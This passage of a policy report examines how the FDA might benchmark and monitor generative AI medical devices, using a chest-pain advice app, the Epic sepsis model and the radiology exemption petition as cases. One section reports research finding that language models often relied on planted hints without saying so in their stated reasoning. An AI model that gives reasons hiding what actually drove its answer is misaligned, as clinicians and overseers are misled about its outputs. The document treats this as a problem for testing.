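The same input can also produce different replies. FDA (2024) noted in questions for its advisory committee that makers may intend this variation. If the app gives dangerous advice in one of every 200 replies to a certain message, a tester who sends the message once will almost certainly miss the problem. Sending it 100 times would give only about a 39 percent chance of revealing it.

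The FDA suggests a competency-based approach to evaluating generative AI devices, modeled on how medicine assesses its practitioners. Examiners test a physician's knowledge and judgment on selected cases rather than every possible one, and supervisors then watch the physician at work. Similarly, a company would first benchmark its device by testing it outside clinical care on reusable sets of cases, then seek clinical confirmation under more realistic conditions. In both stages, the company would test the finished app, including its instructions and safeguards, not just the language model inside it.

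Generative AI's opacity is part of the argument for this approach. Eglovitch reports that the FDA cites two recent studies that describe the technology as too "broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device regulation. The studies recommend more examination of what the software does, with periodic reevaluation and public reporting.

### The two risk axes

The amount of testing would depend on each function's risk, which the FDA would judge by how independently the function acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence has four levels: providing information that does not direct anyone to act, providing information that does, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The table shows some of the FDA's examples, as described in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

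| | Lower consequences | Higher consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Provides information | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether to seek emergency care for chest pain, or how to adjust a daily insulin dose |
| Acts autonomously | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

This structure also appears in ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that as a function becomes more autonomous, people have fewer chances to catch its errors, so a wrong output is more likely to cause harm.

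The chest-pain app belongs to the second level of independence because it directs the patient to act but does not act itself. Wrong advice could have severe consequences, since a patient with a heart attack might stay at home. Adding "talk to your doctor" to each reply would not lower the app's position, because the FDA would judge how directive the advice is in substance. The FDA would also consider how realistic conversations develop, since one that begins with a harmless question about what angina is may end with advice to wait until morning.

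The FDA is also considering whether functions for patients carry greater risk than functions for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge an output. The agency links this idea to the independent-review criterion for decision support, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm adds that the two frameworks don't match exactly and that the decision support policy has not changed. A user's ability to check an output could therefore affect how much testing a device needs, but the FDA does not propose to require explanations that would make checking easier.

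Covington notes that the FDA does not explain how to tell whether a generative function is a device, how the grid relates to classes I, II and III, or how much evidence each part of the grid would require. A company could therefore place its app correctly on the grid and still not know which studies to run.

### The ten benchmarking elements

The FDA lists ten elements that a benchmark might cover, and which ones are chosen would depend on the device's intended use and risk. The descriptions below summarize an account by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions for AI companies.

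| Group | Element | Examples of failures to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies | Slow or missing advice to seek care, false reassurance, needless alarm |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Giving in to manipulation or hidden instructions, refusing legitimate questions |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Mistakes about guidelines, contraindications or drug interactions |
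| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analyzing information | Missing follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Quantitative analysis | Wrong doses or unit conversions, accepting implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication and comprehension | Language the patient cannot follow, coercive wording, encouraging automation bias |
| Generalizability | Robustness and reproducibility | Different answers after a repeat, a paraphrase or a change of order |
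| Generalizability | Subgroup performance | Worse results for some ages, dialects, accents or levels of literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and acting in several steps | Missing a tool's error, taking an irreversible step without human approval |

The last element applies to agentic systems, which plan a series of steps and use other software to carry them out. The chest-pain app only gives advice, so this element might not apply to it. The app would need close testing on emergencies, where the FDA would count both missed emergencies and false alarms as errors.

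Suppose the company tests two versions on 1,000 simulated conversations, 100 of which describe a real emergency. Version A advises going to hospital in 99 of the 100 emergencies, but also in 450 of the other 900 conversations. Version B does so in 95 of the emergencies and only 90 of the other conversations. Version A misses four fewer emergencies but recommends 360 more unnecessary trips. The benchmark measures this trade-off accurately, but its results don't determine which version is acceptable.

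Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that companies would choose their acceptance criteria, scoring rules and expert judges in advance. That would stop a company from looking at the results and then picking the criterion that favored its preferred version. Lenz objects that the FDA does not discuss how companies should derive the criteria for products whose outputs vary, and argues that this question should be settled before the methods of assessment. This is a good objection, because the choice between versions A and B depends entirely on the criteria.

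The FDA would expect the judges, whether people or language models, to be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. A language model judge could score thousands of conversations cheaply, but it might share the tested model's mistakes, particularly if both were trained on similar text. Innolitics recommends checking the judge against a smaller set of conversations that people have scored.

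Public benchmarks have a further weakness, which the FDA calls data contamination. If the model's training text included the test questions, a high score may reflect memorization. The FDA also names a lack of representativeness, as well as saturation, where most models score so well that the test no longer distinguishes them.

### Whether the benchmarks test stated reasons

In Innolitics's summary, none of the ten elements tests whether the reasons a device gives are the ones that led to its answer. The phrase "task fidelity" refers to how well the device performs the clinical task, not to how accurately it reports its reasons.

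Calibration comes fairly close to explainability. When a calibrated app reports 80 percent confidence, it is right in about 80 of 100 cases. A company can check this by comparing the confidence levels with the correct answers, without looking at the app's reasons. An app could be perfectly calibrated and still give a false account of what influenced its answers.

The communication element includes automation bias, so a tester might examine whether the app's wording encourages people to trust it too much. That would be useful if the app gives persuasive but wrong reasons for an answer, but it would not reveal whether medically sound reasons played any part in producing the answer.

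Suppose the app tells a patient, "Your pain gets worse when you press on your chest, so it is probably a strained muscle." A tester could check that reason directly by removing the detail about pressing and running the conversation again. If the app still gave a strained muscle as the probable cause, and changed its advice only when the tester raised the patient's age from 34 to 64, age would have mattered more than the stated reason. A company could add this test with little extra work, because the robustness tests also involve changing the input and comparing the replies. Those tests check whether the advice stays the same after changes that should not matter, while this one would change the facts that the app cited.

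### Why written reasons can differ from the computation

A language model generates its reasons the same way it generates its answer, by predicting words, not by reading from a record of its calculation. Training mainly rewards text that resembles good human writing, pleases people or leads to a correct answer. A model can score well on all three while omitting something that influenced its answer. Researchers call written reasons faithful if they reflect what led to the answer, which is fidelity applied to text.

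*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' step-by-step reasoning acknowledges what influenced their answers. The researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged using it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent, averaged over six kinds of hint. Brevity does not explain the omissions, because reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

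Newer models have replaced both of these, and the hints were artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current medical product would omit an influence. The method shows more clearly why reading the reasons is not enough, since the researchers could detect the omissions only by planting the hints and knowing what the model did without them.

Medical records contain similar hints. A nurse might write "probably anxiety" in the notes of a patient with chest pain. A model could base its advice on that remark but cite only the patient's age and normal pulse as reasons. A physician who read those reasons would find nothing wrong with them and would not know that the model had relied on the nurse's remark.

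Models that read images can have the opposite problem of citing evidence they didn't use. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that LLaVA-RAD nearly always gave the same answer with or without the chest X-ray. If it had justified those answers by describing the X-ray, even an accurate description would have explained almost nothing about how it reached them.

A benchmark can still detect the harm in both cases. A tester could add the nurse's remark to 500 records and count how often the advice changes, or remove the images and see whether accuracy falls. Either test measures an unwanted influence directly and would work equally well on an app that gave no reasons. But the company would have to think of the influence before testing for it, and faithful reasons could reveal influences that nobody had considered.

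### From benchmark to clinic

Benchmarks use prepared cases, which may not resemble what frightened people type into a phone. The FDA therefore discusses five forms of clinical confirmation, ordered by increasing rigor and patient exposure. The table applies them to the chest-pain app.

| Form | How it could work for the app | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The app receives stored messages from real patients whose final diagnoses are on file | The app cannot ask those patients its own follow-up questions |
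| Shadow deployment | The app follows live calls to a nurse line and records advice that nobody on the call sees | Nobody acts on the advice |
| Standardized patient interactions | Trained actors describe set symptoms to the app | Actors may be clearer and calmer than real patients |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge how the app handled real cases | Clinicians may disagree or overlook the same error |
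| Prospective study | Patients use the app and researchers record what happens to them | Rare errors, unless the study is very large |

The FDA says a prospective study might not be necessary for every device. It does not say which forms of evaluation an app in this part of the grid would need. Retrospective evaluation seems weak for a conversational product, because much of the app's competence lies in asking the right next question. Actors could test that skill safely, and a prospective study could then show whether patients follow the advice.

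Sample size is a serious difficulty. If the app handles *n* emergencies and misses none, the 95 percent upper limit for its true miss rate is roughly 3/*n*. To show that it misses fewer than 1 in 100, the company would need about 300 emergencies with no misses. If only 5 percent of callers to the nurse line have an emergency, the shadow deployment would have to cover about 6,000 calls. Simulated emergencies are much easier to collect, which is one reason to do most testing in benchmarks, but their results apply to real patients only if the simulations are realistic. The FDA acknowledges that such studies may not be large enough for the usual measures of effectiveness, and asks for advice on how large they should be.

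Many conversations also have no single correct reply. For these, the FDA considers comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with a median clinician in practice. The second standard can be much easier to meet. If five nurses miss 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9 of the same 100 emergencies, the median nurse misses 4. An app that missed 4 would match the median, although two of the nurses did better and a panel that discussed each case might miss none.

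### A confidential file on the underlying model

The company behind the chest-pain app probably rents its language model from the developer of a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many companies use in their products. The company may know little about the model's training data, and the developer may update the model without asking the company.

To help with this, the FDA raises the idea of a Foundation Model Device Master File. The model's developer would voluntarily send the FDA confidential information, and device makers could refer to it in their submissions with the developer's permission. Innolitics lists the contents the FDA has in mind:

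- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data;
- known failures in health care, and benchmark results for subgroups;
- safeguards, and whether audit logs are available;
- commitments to notify device makers of updates.

A file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. The list also does not cover whether the model's written reasons are faithful, although the developer may be best placed to study that.

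The file would give reviewers more information but give clinicians and patients none, and the FDA's 2025 draft divides these audiences in the same way. It would also depend on developers choosing to take part. The FDA writes that they have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the file useful. Innolitics suggests that developers could publish more of this information in their model cards to attract medical customers, which would also help hospitals.

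### What commenters asked for

RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments offering a wide variety of advice. Many of the most visible requests concern risk, responsibility and test methods more than the reasons for individual outputs.

The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Earlier, at the FDA's advisory committee meeting in November 2024, the committee's chair had summarized the AMA's priorities as transparency, validation, workflow integration, and privacy and security, according to FDA minutes. Transparency here need not mean explainability, since disclosing test results would also count.

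The American Hospital Association submitted comments to the FDA on regulating generative AI medical devices, as its news service reported in *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). Provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). The experiments on wrong advice help explain this request. If physicians often accept a wrong answer even when it comes with reasons, showing them the reasons is a weak reason to hold them responsible for the result.

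Before the discussion paper came out, the Consumer Technology Association asked the FDA to use existing frameworks for generative AI and to "streamline transparency metrics". Its members, who include technology and device makers, would presumably prefer one common set of disclosures to different requests from each reviewer or customer. A common set could also help buyers compare products, as long as it wasn't too short.

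The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes in principle but argues that companies and reviewers lack a consistent way to place a product on them. The Chamber, which represents device makers, model developers and health systems among others, asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It worries that if a small change in a product's description led to a much heavier burden, companies would design products to fit the boundary rather than to address the actual risk.

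The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", which could imply that a device has general, human-like ability. It would prefer tests of specific tasks that show where a system performs reliably, where it does not and what uncertainties remain. A company could provide this transparency about performance without explaining individual outputs. The ten elements already divide competence into fairly specific skills, so the two approaches may differ less in practice than in wording.

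A more substantial disagreement is over whether the FDA should presume that a function is riskier because a patient uses it. The Chamber opposes that presumption and would look instead at whether safeguards, such as review by a qualified person, come between the output and a clinical decision. Both views lead to the same result for the chest-pain app, since nobody reviews the advice before the patient acts on it. They would differ for an app that prepares questions for a patient's next appointment, where the Chamber's approach seems more accurate.

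Some lawyers have also objected to the analogy with physicians. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that they question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the United States, the states license physicians, and the FDA regulates products.

### The first cleared device with a language model

Reports conflict on whether the FDA has already authorized a generative AI device. MedTech Dive reported that, as of the November 2024 meeting, none of the nearly 1,000 authorized AI devices used generative AI. In September 2026, it reported that no device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". But Innolitics reports that UpDoc's software, which uses a language model to talk with patients, was cleared on December 23, 2025, under submission number K253281. UpDoc announced the clearance six months later.

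The 2024 statement was correct at the time, but the claim that no authorized device uses generative AI has been wrong since that clearance. The September report can be reconciled with the clearance in two ways. A company may have clearance for a product that it hasn't yet put on the market. The phrase "in a regulated way" could also refer to devices in which the generative model itself makes the medical decision, and UpDoc's device doesn't appear to work that way. Innolitics describes the cleared product as a conversational interface to a deterministic protocol, supervised by a clinician. A deterministic protocol follows fixed rules, so the same inputs always lead to the same recommendation.

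This design avoids much of the problem with written reasons. The maker can state exactly which rule produced a recommendation, as with the point score for pneumonia, because the software uses that rule to calculate it. The language model can still introduce an error before the protocol runs. If a patient says that a reading was "one fifteen" and the model records 150, the protocol will apply a correct rule to the wrong number. Showing the patient or clinician the recorded value would expose that mistake better than explaining the rule.

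The clearance may influence other companies before any guidance does. Covington notes that the FDA authorized predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, years before Congress and the agency's guidance formalized them. A maker whose language model also gathers information for a fixed protocol could try to use UpDoc's product as its predicate if the intended use is the same. The maker of the chest-pain app would have a harder time, because its language model, rather than a fixed protocol, determines who should go to the hospital.

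## Monitoring: how safety is checked after an AI device is in use

An AI device can perform worse after it passes testing, even if its software hasn't changed. The hospital may have bought a new scanner, or a new disease may have changed its mix of patients. Engineers call such a change in a device's inputs or performance drift. FDA therefore accepts in the 2025 draft that development and testing before sale may not completely control a device's risks. Someone has to catch the remaining problems while the device is in use, and the law assigns only part of that work.

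### What the law requires and what the FDA recommends

Makers of authorized devices have three main binding duties after sale, each in its own part of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

| Duty | When it applies | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse event reports (Part 803) | The maker learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way likely to do so if it happened again | 30 calendar days |
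| Reports of corrections and removals (Part 806) | The maker fixes or withdraws devices already in use to reduce a risk to health | 10 working days |
| Quality management system (Part 820) | At all times; it covers risk management, complaints, design changes and corrective action | None |

Hospitals have a narrower reporting duty. They must report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, but reporting malfunctions is voluntary. Physicians' offices have no reporting duty. The second row of the table covers recalls. A software recall is often an update or a warning letter, and the product stays in use.

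FDA writes that makers must monitor performance and report under Parts 803 and 806, but those parts deal with individual events, and a slow decline in accuracy may produce no event that anyone recognizes. The draft recommends a performance monitoring plan to find such declines. The plan would describe how the maker will detect changes in performance and in their likely causes, such as a different mix of patients, corrupted input data or new habits among users. It would also describe how the maker will release fixes and tell users what the monitoring found.

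Whether a monitoring plan becomes binding depends on the device's route to market. For a 510(k), the FDA generally does not require a plan unless it is already a special control for that type of device. The agency may create such a control in a De Novo decision, and it can make a plan a condition of premarket approval. The great majority of AI devices came through the 510(k) route, so most makers can decide for themselves whether to commit to a plan. Reviewers of a 510(k) also don't generally check compliance with the quality system rules.

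### The predetermined change control plan

When monitoring finds a decline, the maker needs to be able to correct it quickly. A significant change to a device normally needs a new submission, but a predetermined change control plan lets the maker get permission in advance. The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance recommends that a plan have three parts, which the table illustrates with an invented product for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays.

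| Part | What it should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, in enough detail to test it; whether it is automatic or manual, and whether it affects every site | Retrain the model to work with portable X-ray machines as well as fixed ones |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will manage data, retrain, test and release the change, with acceptance criteria | Sensitivity of at least 90 percent on portable images, and a loss of no more than 1 point on fixed ones |
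| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and together with the others, and how the protocol controls the risks | Portable images mostly show very sick patients, so retraining on them might cause more false alarms in healthier people |

If the retrained model reached 92 percent on portable images but fell from 93 to 90 percent on fixed ones, it would fail the second criterion, and the maker could not release it under the plan. The planned changes must also keep the device within its intended use, so the maker could not use the plan to turn software for collapsed lungs into software for lung cancer.

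A maker that departs from an authorized plan loses the exemption from a new submission for that change. The statute lets the FDA require a plan to include performance requirements, labeling for the device as it changes, and notification if the device does not function as intended under the plan.

In comments to the FDA, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA (2026)) complains that such plans are voluntary and that makers use them inconsistently. It wants the FDA to require them, because a model that has to stay fixed while patients and scanners change may become less safe. This is a fair argument for updates, but an authorized plan only permits a maker to make changes, so a mandatory plan would help patients only if it also required the maker to look for drift.

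A plan's acceptance criteria usually concern performance. A retrained model could meet all of them while relying on different features of the image, including a new shortcut. A careful maker could repeat its search for shortcuts after each retraining, but performance criteria alone would not require this.

### Three ways to look for drift

Monitoring can compare a device's inputs, its outputs or its accuracy with what the maker or hospital expects.

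| Check | What it compares | Needs a confirmed diagnosis? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input monitoring | Patients' ages, image brightness or missing values, now and in the test data | No | A change in how a disease relates to the inputs |
| Output monitoring | The share of patients flagged, or the average score, over time | No | Errors that leave the totals about the same |
| Confirmed diagnoses | The device's results and what the patients turned out to have | Yes | Problems that are recent, rare or never confirmed |

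Input monitoring can quickly detect changes in the data, such as darker images on a new scanner's first day, but it cannot show whether those changes affect the device's performance. Kore and colleagues (2024) tested drift detectors on real chest X-rays, including some taken as COVID-19 emerged. They found that tracking a model's performance was a poor way to detect changes in its inputs, and that the detectors' success depended heavily on the number of images and the kind of patient. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) cites this study as evidence that declining performance is hard to notice. However, the study tested whether changes in the data could be detected, and such changes may or may not lower performance.

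Output monitoring is just as quick but can fail to detect missed disease. For example, software might screen for a cancer present in 1 percent of patients, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90 percent each. Among 1,000 patients, it would correctly flag 9 of the 10 with cancer and wrongly flag 99 others, for a total of 108. If its sensitivity fell to 80 percent, it would flag 107. Someone monitoring only the number of flags would not notice that the software now missed two cancers instead of one.

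### How many confirmed cases it takes

Confirmed diagnoses measure sensitivity directly, but they accumulate slowly. Let p₀ be the expected sensitivity and p₁ the reduced one. The approximate number of confirmed cases needed is:

n = [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

The 1.645 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.842 sets the chance of detecting a real fall at 80 percent. For a fall from 90 to 80 percent, the formula gives [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1]², or about 69 cases. The table applies the formula to the cancer software, assuming each hospital screens 500 patients a month.

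| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cancers needed | Patients screened | Time at one hospital | Time at 20 hospitals sharing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 20 | 2,000 | 4 months | 6 days |
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 6,900 | 14 months | 3 weeks |
| 90% to 85% | 253 | 25,300 | More than 4 years | 11 weeks |

A single hospital would probably replace its scanner or the software before it could detect the smallest of these declines. Sharing data speeds detection, but only if all the hospitals have the same problem. If sensitivity fell to 80 percent at one of the 20 hospitals, the combined sensitivity would drop only to 89.5 percent, so a registry has to examine each site as well as the total.

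These times are also optimistic because they assume that every cancer is eventually found. Hospitals follow up flagged patients, often with a biopsy, and send most of the others home. Suppose the software's sensitivity has fallen to 80 percent and 100 patients have cancer. Doctors confirm the 80 cancers it flagged, but only 5 of the 20 it missed are diagnosed within a year. The hospital counts 80 detections among 85 known cancers and calculates a sensitivity of 94 percent, which is higher than the 90 percent the maker promised. The same method would have given 97 percent at the original sensitivity, so a real drop of ten points appears as a drop of three.

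A hospital can correct for this by fully investigating a random sample of the patients the software cleared. Because the disease is so rare, the hospital would find only about two missed cancers in every 1,000 people it rechecked. Such checks are more practical for common conditions with a quick, cheap confirmatory test.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of a clinical model after release involved a sepsis model that had not gone through FDA authorization. The health records company Epic supplied it to hundreds of hospitals, where it repeatedly scored each patient's risk of sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared its scores with the outcomes of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

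Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model missed 1,709 of them (67 percent) at the alert threshold the researchers used, even though it would have raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays. Only 12 percent of the patients with alerts had sepsis. The model's AUC, the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, was 0.63. Epic had reported values from 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. The model also added little to what clinicians already knew, since it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

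Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model locally before using it, as the company expects. In 2022, Epic overhauled the model, revised its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients. Kamran and colleagues (2024) later found a likely reason for the gap between the company's figures and the hospital's. The original model seems to have picked up signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis. On Michigan stays from 2018 to 2020, its AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole stay, but 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 0.53, barely better than chance, for predictions made before anyone ordered a blood culture.

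This was mainly a fault present from the start, and an independent test before release could have found it. The same model also illustrates drift. In a separate study of 24 hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43 percent as COVID-19 arrived in 2020, even though the hospitals had about a third fewer patients. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 percent. Michigan switched the alerts off that April. Counting alerts was enough to detect a change, but not to determine how many of the extra alerts were wrong.

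### Why missed diagnoses seldom reach the FDA

The FDA's main source of reports of problems with authorized devices is its public database, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined the database's reports on about 950 AI devices authorized from 2010 to 2023. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports. The paper concluded that the system is inadequate for judging the safety of AI devices, partly because its categories suit a broken part better than a model whose data have shifted. Few reports about a product may mean that it is safe or that nobody recognized its errors.

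Several things must happen before a tumor that the software missed is reported. The cancer must first be found, perhaps two years later and at another hospital. Someone must then look up the old scan and discover that software had read it. That person must decide that the software contributed to the harm, even though the radiologist also missed the tumor. Finally, the hospital or the manufacturer must file a report.

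Another obstacle is the legal definition of a malfunction, which is a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A product with a stated sensitivity of 90 percent is expected to miss one case in ten, so a single miss looks like normal operation. Only the rate of misses could show a fault, and it cannot be calculated from individual reports because they do not include the number of patients the device has examined. A miss that causes serious injury may still be reportable without a malfunction, but someone must first connect the injury to the miss.

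Recalls are better evidence of confirmed faults. In the 2025 study of early recalls by Lee and colleagues, 60 of 950 AI devices accounted for 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, with 109 recalls. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorization, which is more consistent with faults present at release than with gradual drift. But many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall.

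Publicly traded companies made a little over half of the devices and accounted for more than 90 percent of the recalls. Their products may be worse, but the companies may also have more users and better systems for handling complaints, and so find more of their own faults. For the same reason, the link between recalls and missing validation, which Lee and colleagues also reported, is not a direct measure of harm.

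### The 2025 request for comment

On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked for practical advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. The request's topics included performance metrics, data sources and triggers for reassessing a device, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency noted that makers mainly evaluate AI devices with retrospective tests or static benchmarks. Medical Device Network reported that these methods establish a baseline but are not designed to predict behavior in changing conditions. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports that the agency listed changes in clinical practice and health care infrastructure among the causes of drift.

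The hospitals' reply, the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), criticizes the reporting system for having categories such as malfunction, injury and death but none specific to AI. The association suggests adding fields for an algorithm's stability and for differences between the training data and the patients a device now serves. It wants vendors to do the monitoring because the "black box" nature of many products makes their flaws harder for hospitals to find, and because many small and rural hospitals don't have the staff. Under its proposal, set thresholds would trigger further evaluation, and vendors would have to inform users.

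The American College of Radiology put more weight on local work, especially acceptance testing at each site before use, governance and continuous monitoring.

Both groups are partly right, because the necessary information is divided between vendors and hospitals. The vendor knows the model and may see its outputs at many hospitals, while each hospital knows which of its patients turned out to be ill. Neither can calculate the device's sensitivity alone, so hospitals would still have to send diagnoses to vendors even if a rule gave vendors the whole task. Funding is also a difficulty, since practices receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI, as the American College of Radiology (2026) pointed out in later comments.

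The hospital association also asked the FDA not to apply any monitoring standards to non-device decision support software. This is consistent with the statute, but a tool like Epic's would be exempt from the standards whenever it qualified for the statutory exclusion. The association also proposed letting vendors who submit detailed monitoring plans get more uses of a product cleared with fewer applications, a much more modest request than one company had already made.

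### The petition to exempt radiology software

On October 22, 2025, a consultancy acting for the Australian company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review. The request covered software that marks possible abnormalities, assesses them, or moves urgent scans to the front of the queue. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification* (2025) announced the petition in the Federal Register that December.

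Only a maker with at least one earlier clearance for a similar product could use the exemption. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* explains that such a maker could meet requirements after sale instead of filing a new 510(k) for each new capability. The maker would still have to satisfy the existing special controls and quality system rules. According to the American College of Radiology, the petition would have added controls, including a monitoring plan, results that hospitals could export, instructions within the software, and a training program at each site.

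Harrison.ai defends the proposal in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*. It says the United States could be short of as many as 42,000 radiologists by 2033, yet AI assists with only about 1 percent of diagnostic radiology tasks there. It attributes this low use to regulation. The shortage is a reason to move quickly, since patients are also at risk while their scans wait to be read. But regulation is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the low use. Carey notes in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025. The lack of payment for monitoring may also discourage hospitals from using AI.

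Most of the more than 45 comments opposed the petition. RSNA argued that one successful product does not guarantee another, because a model for mammograms and a model for lung nodules use different images and fail in different ways. It also warned that failures in radiology AI may be silent, appearing as missed findings or late diagnoses, and that systems for catching them after sale are underdeveloped. The National Center for Health Research objected that the FDA was supposed to consider whether a type of device had a significant history of problems, but weak reporting often makes that history impossible to know. It described adverse event reporting as voluntary, which overlooks the reporting duties of manufacturers and hospitals, but errors that nobody notices weaken the record even where reporting is mandatory.

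The American College of Radiology took a middle position, listing changes it would want if the FDA granted the petition. One was a public model card for each exempt product, since there would be no public summary without a 510(k). Another was mandatory participation in an independent national registry that compares each site's results with national figures. The worked example supports such a registry, but the college runs one and would benefit from the rule.

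The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists the agency's concerns as variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *This Week at FDA* that the agency argued that an exemption would be against the public interest and that the law did not allow it.

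One of the FDA's reasons came from its records of all the 510(k)s it had cleared over several years under one product code for this kind of software. It had put every submission on hold during review, in each case partly because of deficiencies in the performance tests or their results, even though many of the manufacturers already had a similar product on the market. This is good evidence that experience with one product does not ensure that a manufacturer's next tests will be sound. The evidence covers only one product code, and a deficient test does not prove that the device was bad, but under the exemption no reviewer would have asked for a better test.

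Another reason was that the FDA disputed the petition's claim that radiologists would readily detect changes that affect safety, by looking at the images or through routine testing. According to Carey, the FDA answered that the patient's true disease state may be unknown until the output has already led to a misdiagnosis. With a screening mammogram, for example, a physician often cannot tell a true positive from a false one without a biopsy, and a heatmap would not change that. The FDA suggested that makers use change control plans instead.

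### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

Four months later, the FDA raised a related idea in its discussion paper on generative AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks at authorization in return for more monitoring afterward. The petition would have removed FDA review of each new product and gave the agency no way to evaluate individual monitoring plans. Under the discussion paper's idea, the FDA would still review every device before sale, but with less complete evidence.

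The paper describes three ways a maker could monitor a device: repeating its benchmark tests at intervals, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for signs of declining performance. These methods would find different problems. A repeated benchmark could show that an update to the underlying language model had made the device worse, but because its cases stay the same, it would not detect a change in the patients. Clinician review covers real patients but finds rare errors slowly. If a device gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 500 conversations, a monthly review of 100 conversations has about an 18 percent chance of including an example. At 50,000 conversations a month, around 100 people would receive dangerous advice that month.

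The argument for the trade is that some errors are too rare for any affordable trial to find, and that delay also harms patients whom a good device would have helped. Against this, patients would bear the added risk while the systems meant to protect them miss many errors. The evidence on MAUDE and on missed diagnoses makes this objection serious for software whose mistakes are discovered late. The objection is weaker when the correct answer is known within days, as with advice on whether chest pain is an emergency, as long as someone records each patient's outcome.

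Lenz points out that the idea is not new. In earlier guidance on weighing benefits and risks, the FDA's device center said that collecting data after sale might allow it to authorize a device while questions about effectiveness remained, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to do so. She also sees a gap in the quality system rules, which call for new verification when a maker changes a design, because a generative device may drift without any distinct change. She thinks the FDA may need new legal powers for this kind of monitoring.

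The FDA's power to enforce matters as much as its power to collect data. It can order a recall when there is a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, but a fall in accuracy from 90 to 84 percent might not clearly meet that test. If a maker agreed, as a condition of authorization, to suspend its device when accuracy fell below 85 percent, nobody would have to argue later about whether the decline justified suspension. Covington reads the discussion paper as a sign that the FDA may be open to moving some assurance to after sale, but the agency has so far only asked whether it should.

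### Tracing a failure to its cause

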